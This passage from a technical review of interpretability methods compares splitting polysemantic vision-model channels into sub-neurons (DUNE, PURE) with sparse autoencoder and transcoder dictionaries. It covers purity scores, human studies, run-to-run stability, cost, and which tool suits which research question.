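| Original channels | 9.9 | 18.2 | 6 |
| DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 4 |
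| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 2 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 23.4 | 27.5 | 3 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 17.4 | 19.1 | 5 |

DUNE has the highest C-Score in the table, more than three times that of the original channels. Its SIM@1 is only 0.3 higher than theirs, which is not a clear improvement because repeated runs of DUNE on different samples of the data had a standard deviation of 0.6. The judges preferred DUNE to the original channels but ranked three of the autoencoders above it.

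The original channels had a higher SIM@1 than DINOv2's neurons, which may have left less room for improvement. Much more predictable units were still possible, since the matching pursuit autoencoder reached 33.0 on the same layer. Training with class labels does not explain the result either. Both ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer ViT-B/16 were trained with them, yet on ViT-B/16 DUNE raised SIM@1 from 11.3 to 42.9 and the judges ranked DUNE first.

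A more likely explanation is that the sub-neurons still share many inputs. The images that activate each sub-neuron most strongly could then be coherent, even if it follows the original channel's mixed behaviour at lower activations. The C-Score would rise and SIM@1 would stay about the same, as happened here. Measuring how much of each sub-neuron's response comes from shared weights would test this.

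The ConvNeXt V2 results show that splitting can make the images that most strongly activate a convolutional channel more alike, but not that each sub-neuron has one meaning over its whole activation range. The results also come from one layer of one network, so they may not be typical of convolutional networks.

The evaluations of the other two splitting methods do not fill this gap. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated PURE on ResNets using CLIP distances, which cover only the most strongly activating images. Hesse and colleagues measured their sub-neurons' responses to two classes of photograph and inspected the optimised images.

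### When the images and the network disagree

Measures of image similarity can also mark a correct split as wrong, or a wrong split as correct. In channel 271 of ResNet-50, CLIP separated toy windmills from dogs' ears, although the channel may respond to a triangular shape that they share. Dreyer and colleagues found similar disagreements in channel 1032, which seems to respond to lines that spread out from a centre, and in channel 1121, whose pattern is harder to name. In these channels, CLIP tended to group images by animal, such as dogs or monkeys.

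Using the network's own embeddings, as the C-Score does, would probably not solve this problem. The embedding includes every channel in the layer, so a windmill and a dog's ear could differ in hundreds of other channels even if channel 271 responds to the same shape in both.

Contribution vectors can also mislead. Their groupings differed from CLIP's in the lacewing and buckeye channels (614 and 1055), and CLIP's may be better. If the vectors only separate one class from the rest, the remaining group could still mix several meanings.

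New images could help decide such cases. Researchers could test channel 271 on plain triangles, much as Hamblin and colleagues tested a circle detector on arcs. If the channel responded strongly to many kinds of triangles, "triangular shape" would describe it better than "windmills and dogs' ears". A response to only those two objects would strengthen the case for two meanings.

Whether to count meanings as people see them or as the network uses them depends on the purpose. Groups used to label a channel's images need to make sense to people, while groups used to predict its response to a new image should follow the inputs that drive it, even if people would give two groups the same name. For example, a dog-head detector with separate inputs for left and right profiles has one meaning for labelling, but splitting it into two groups may be useful for prediction. Examining the later layers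 is not enough to decide how to count, because they receive only the channel's total, which is the same whichever sub-neuron supplied it.

### Tests with people

There seems to be no published study in which people judged explicit sub-neurons. None of the three main splitting papers includes one, and Dreyer and colleagues leave human feedback to future work. The closest test is by O'Mahony and colleagues, who had eight people look for intruders among images for concept vectors.

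Larger studies have tested other kinds of units. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, developed the score on which the C-Score is based. They showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, answered by 71 people in total, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

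This is good evidence that such scores reflect large differences that people can see, but it does not directly validate the C-Score. Pach and colleagues used a separate image model for the embeddings and a broad set of images, while the C-Score uses the network's own embeddings and only the top 100 images.

Models may also detect similarities that people miss. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, vision models were considerably better than people at finding the odd one out in a set of images. A grid that a model rates as coherent might therefore not look coherent to a person.

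In the same work, participants saw images from one fairly pure neuron in some questions and a mixture from two neurons in others, so the researchers knew how many themes to expect. A study of split channels could use the same design, showing images from one sub-neuron or a mixture from two and asking how many themes there are.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes another suitable test in its evaluation of how well people understand features of recent vision models. Participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. The paper studies features from sparse autoencoders, partly to avoid polysemantic neurons. If splitting a channel works, people should make better predictions from a sub-neuron's images than from the original channel's.

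### Several descriptions for one unit

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each unit in a language model several descriptions instead of splitting it. For each unit, they collect about 1,000 texts from the top 1% of activations, group them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model describe each cluster. To test a description, they generate ten texts that match it and compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the unit more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance level.

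For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives one description. The average over all five was 0.65, almost the same as the earlier method's. The best description may score higher partly because it is picked from five attempts, especially with only ten matching texts per test.

Using more clusters raised the best description's score but lowered the average, because it divided coherent patterns. Splitting a channel that has only one meaning causes a similar problem. On autoencoder features from the language model Gemma, the five descriptions averaged 0.43, while an existing single description scored 0.62.

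Kopf and colleagues also asked seven people to label the clusters for eight units and rate how similar the labels were. The ratings generally agreed with the automatic score. For one polysemantic neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and the automatic score was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means a single consistent meaning. The sample is too small to show how well the score works in general.

Describing each original channel with several concepts would also be a tougher baseline for splitting. SIM@1 allows one concept per unit, so it gives a low score to any channel with two meanings. In the four-image example, "cat" and "car" together predict the original channel's activations as perfectly as "cat" alone predicts those of the cat sub-neuron. Oikarinen and Weng already describe image channels with weighted lists of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Giving the original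 channel as many concepts as it has sub-neurons would show whether splitting makes its behaviour more predictable than a list does. Bağcı and colleagues do not report this comparison.

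## Choosing between splitting channels and learning a dictionary of features

Instead of splitting channels one at a time, researchers can learn a dictionary, which is a new set of features for a whole layer. These features can combine channels freely, but unlike a split, a dictionary only approximates the layer.

### How a dictionary describes a layer

Most dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations at one position as a weighted sum of directions:

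activations ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Each direction is a mixture of channels and stands for one feature. Training brings the sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength, as close as possible to the original activations while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The main comparison by Bağcı and colleagues used autoencoders with 6,144 features for DINOv2-B's 768 neurons. Most of these autoencoders were trained with a target of about 20 active features at a time.

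A transcoder also learns sparse features, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains transcoders with one penalty for prediction errors and another for active features, and the user sets the balance between them. Researchers can use the incoming weights of a transcoder's features to trace them to earlier features, which an autoencoder does not allow directly. But the learned weights may compute the output differently from the original layer, as in Olah's toy model.

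### Purity and accuracy

The table shows results for DINOv2-B with about eight new units per original neuron. The judges ranked 12 methods, including the original neurons. Accuracy is the network's score on ImageNet when each method's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations.

| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Judges' rank | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 9 | 84.3% | 100% |
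| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 2 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 3 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 4 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 1 | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 11 | 79.7% | 82.2% |

DUNE has the highest C-Score and SIM@1 and loses no accuracy, but its lead in purity is smaller than the C-Scores suggest. Its SIM@1 is only 1.1 above the archetypal autoencoder's, and DUNE's score had a standard deviation of 0.9 over three samples of the data. The average CLIP similarity between the images that activate each unit most strongly was 68.0 for DUNE, 65.5 for matching pursuit and 64.8 for the archetypal autoencoder.

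The judges ranked semi-NMF first, but its reconstruction lowered the network's accuracy by six percentage points. A JumpReLU autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variation, but its features scored lower than the original neurons on both C-Score and SIM@1. No learned dictionary in the comparison was both nearly exact and much purer than the original neurons.

The transcoder's poor result may not hold for transcoders in general. Bağcı and colleagues gave it the same basic design as the oldest type of autoencoder they tested, which scored even lower on both purity measures. They also chose the learned dictionaries' settings for good reconstruction and sparsity, so other settings might have produced purer features.

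The number of units matters as well. The table below gives SIM@1 on the same layer for dictionaries of different sizes.

| New units per original neuron | DUNE | Archetypal autoencoder | Matching pursuit autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.6 | 40.4 | 32.4 |
| 8 | 34.1 | 33.0 | 31.8 |
| 16 (about 11 for DUNE) | 36.2 | 26.1 | 30.2 |

As the number of units grows, DUNE improves and the archetypal autoencoder gets worse. The smallest archetypal dictionary has the highest score in the table, so a researcher who can choose the size and accept an accuracy of 81.0% might prefer it to any of the splits.

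On ViT-B/16, the transformer trained with class labels, the archetypal autoencoder had a higher average SIM@1 than DUNE (45.1 against 42.9). But its standard deviation over three runs was 7.9, compared with 0.15 for DUNE, so the difference could easily be due to chance. DUNE had the higher C-Score (71.1 against 59.2), and the judges ranked it first. The methods' approximations lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

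The autoencoders had a clearer advantage on SIM@1 with the larger DINOv2-L, as they did with ConvNeXt V2. On DINOv2-L, the archetypal autoencoder scored 37.2 and DUNE scored 30.2.

### Stability over repeated runs

A dictionary can change each time researchers train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

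Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same DINOv2-B data, matched the resulting units between runs, and averaged their cosine similarities. DUNE scored 91.7%, the archetypal autoencoder 86.9%, matching pursuit 78.1% and the transcoder 65.1%.

This comparison is easier for DUNE because the learned dictionaries started from different random weights in each run. DUNE has no random start, so only small variations in the GPU clustering could change its result. A fully reproducible method would score 100%, as principal component analysis did. But DUNE's score falls when a neuron splits into a different number of parts from one run to another. If one run produced five parts and another six, a similarity of 0.90 would fall to about 0.73. The purity scores were similar on different samples of the data, but Bağcı and colleagues do not report whether the same sub-neurons reappeared.

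The archetypal autoencoder's score also needs careful interpretation. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) introduced the method to make dictionaries more stable by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of data points. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the standard implementation starts every run with the same directions. The distance between pairs of dictionaries trained on DINOv2 activations, where 0 means identical, was 0.43 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.24 for archetypal ones. It was 0.07 for ordinary autoencoders that started with the same directions as the archetypal ones.

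The shared start therefore explains the stability better than the constraint does, at least in this small test, which used only photographs of rabbits. A shared start may also explain the 86.9%, because Bağcı and colleagues used the same software library and kept the data fixed.

Features that don't recur across separately trained dictionaries aren't necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that these features still tend to lie in a region of activation space that does recur. The features that recur individually carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, so researchers can train several dictionaries and rely mainly on the features the dictionaries share.

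### Running cost

Speed and memory use rarely determine the choice. On an H100 GPU, DINOv2-B processes a batch of 256 images in 374 milliseconds. Adding DUNE raises this to 436 milliseconds, compared with 408 to 418 for most autoencoders, 705 for the transcoder and 1,083 for matching pursuit, which is probably slower because it picks its features one after another. DUNE needs 577 MB of memory, about the same as a standard autoencoder, while the archetypal autoencoder needs 1,461 MB.

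### Features spread over several channels

Splitting cannot combine the parts of a feature that the network spreads over many channels, as InceptionV1 spreads its car feature. Suppose three channels each respond to a different breed of dog with an activation of 6, and a photograph of a car gives the activations (2, 2, 2). Splitting the channels produces three car sub-neurons, each with an activation of 2, but doesn't show that they belong to the same feature.

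A dictionary could have a car feature with direction (1, 1, 1) and a feature for each breed, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It would describe the car as 2 × (1, 1, 1). A car next to a dog of the first breed gives (8, 2, 2), which is 2 × (1, 1, 1) + 6 × (1, 0, 0). The three breed features could also produce (8, 2, 2), but the preference for few active features favours the correct description, which uses only two.

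That preference can also lead to mistakes. If a photograph showed all three breeds faintly, the activations would again be (2, 2, 2), and the autoencoder would wrongly detect a car. Contribution vectors could distinguish this photograph from one of a car, because dogs and cars reach the channels through different inputs. But splitting might miss the car, because the car activates each channel only weakly.

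*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives real examples. InceptionV1 has channels that detect curves at particular orientations, with gaps between the orientations they cover. Gorton's autoencoders found curve features that fill several of these gaps. They also divided a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. The third feature weakened as Gorton increased the penalty for active features. Splitting could perhaps separate this channel too, but it could not supply the missing curve detectors, because each sub-neuron is part of a single channel. Gorton does not measure how common these cases are.

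Features in this network can also span groups of channels with different kernel sizes. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) trained autoencoders on layers mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, the layer where the car feature spreads out, channels with 5×5 kernels accounted for only about 40% to 60% of each animal-part feature.

### Repeated and dense sub-neurons

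Duplicates are another drawback of splitting each channel separately. If 100 neurons in a layer respond to dogs, among other things, DUNE may create 100 dog sub-neurons. Researchers could keep the split exact by leaving the duplicates in place and listing them as a group.

Because DUNE's sub-neurons are dense, a researcher who inspects one position of DINOv2-B sees thousands of numbers instead of about 20 active features. Many are negative, and negative values can be hard to interpret. For example, in the earlier split into cars, cats and dogs, the car sub-neuron's value of −0.42 on the dog photograph was only its share of the bias.

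Density may partly explain DUNE's mixed results on small language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, DUNE scored best on a test of predicting how strongly a unit activates, but several autoencoders beat it on tests of predicting whether a unit is active. On one of those tests, counting a unit as active only above a quarter of its maximum activation raised DUNE's score from 75.9 to 85.5, the best score at that threshold.

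### When exactness matters

The main argument for splitting is that it helps answer questions about a particular channel. If a researcher wants to know why a ResNet-50 channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, a split shows which of its weights contribute to each response. A dictionary might contain a feature that responds only to cauliflowers, but that feature would probably combine many channels and would not explain what this one does.

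Exactness also matters when researchers edit the network, because a dictionary's reconstruction error can change the output even before they make an edit. They can avoid this by adding the error back, or by using the dictionary only to read activations while the original network runs unchanged. But the error remains unexplained and may contain the feature they are looking for.

A split has no such remainder, but it does not necessarily explain the whole channel. With DUNE, the unexplained part ends up in the weights that the sub-neurons share.

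Research on language models offers some support for working with existing units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 transcoders and found that many of their features were close copies of single neurons. In later layers, these copies typically accounted for around half of all feature activations. When the researchers trained the same transcoder twice from different random starts, most features that appeared both times were copies of neurons.

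In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's responses to small input changes agreed with the original layer's at about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The copies alone scored the same. The remaining features, which combine neurons in new ways, scored only 0.05, so they tracked the layer's computation poorly.

Yet some of those combinations were useful. Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons for the colour red, and the transcoder combined two to four neurons into cleaner "red" features. Transcoder features also picked out specific two-word phrases about three-quarters of the time, which single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test split neurons, but these would have the same difficulty as single neurons with any concept that only a combination of neurons identifies.

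### Which tool suits which question

Splitting is the better choice for a question about one channel. A virtual split is enough for sorting the channel's images, but editing requires explicit sub-neurons. Researchers can build these with DUNE in a linear layer or 1×1 convolution, or with class labels if the two meanings match known classes.

Researchers need a dictionary to find out what a whole layer represents or how it encodes a concept across channels. They should train it more than once and check how much of the activations it leaves out. A dictionary is also more practical for layers with larger kernels, where DUNE does not yet work. Even for layers where DUNE does work, the SIM@1 results on ConvNeXt V2 favour autoencoders. Transcoders are useful for studying how features in one layer produce those in the next, provided researchers check the resulting circuits against the original network.

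A researcher can also combine the two approaches. In InceptionV1, for example, they could train an autoencoder on layer 4d, find the channels that contribute most to its car feature, and then compute those channels' contribution vectors to see which inputs drive their response to cars.
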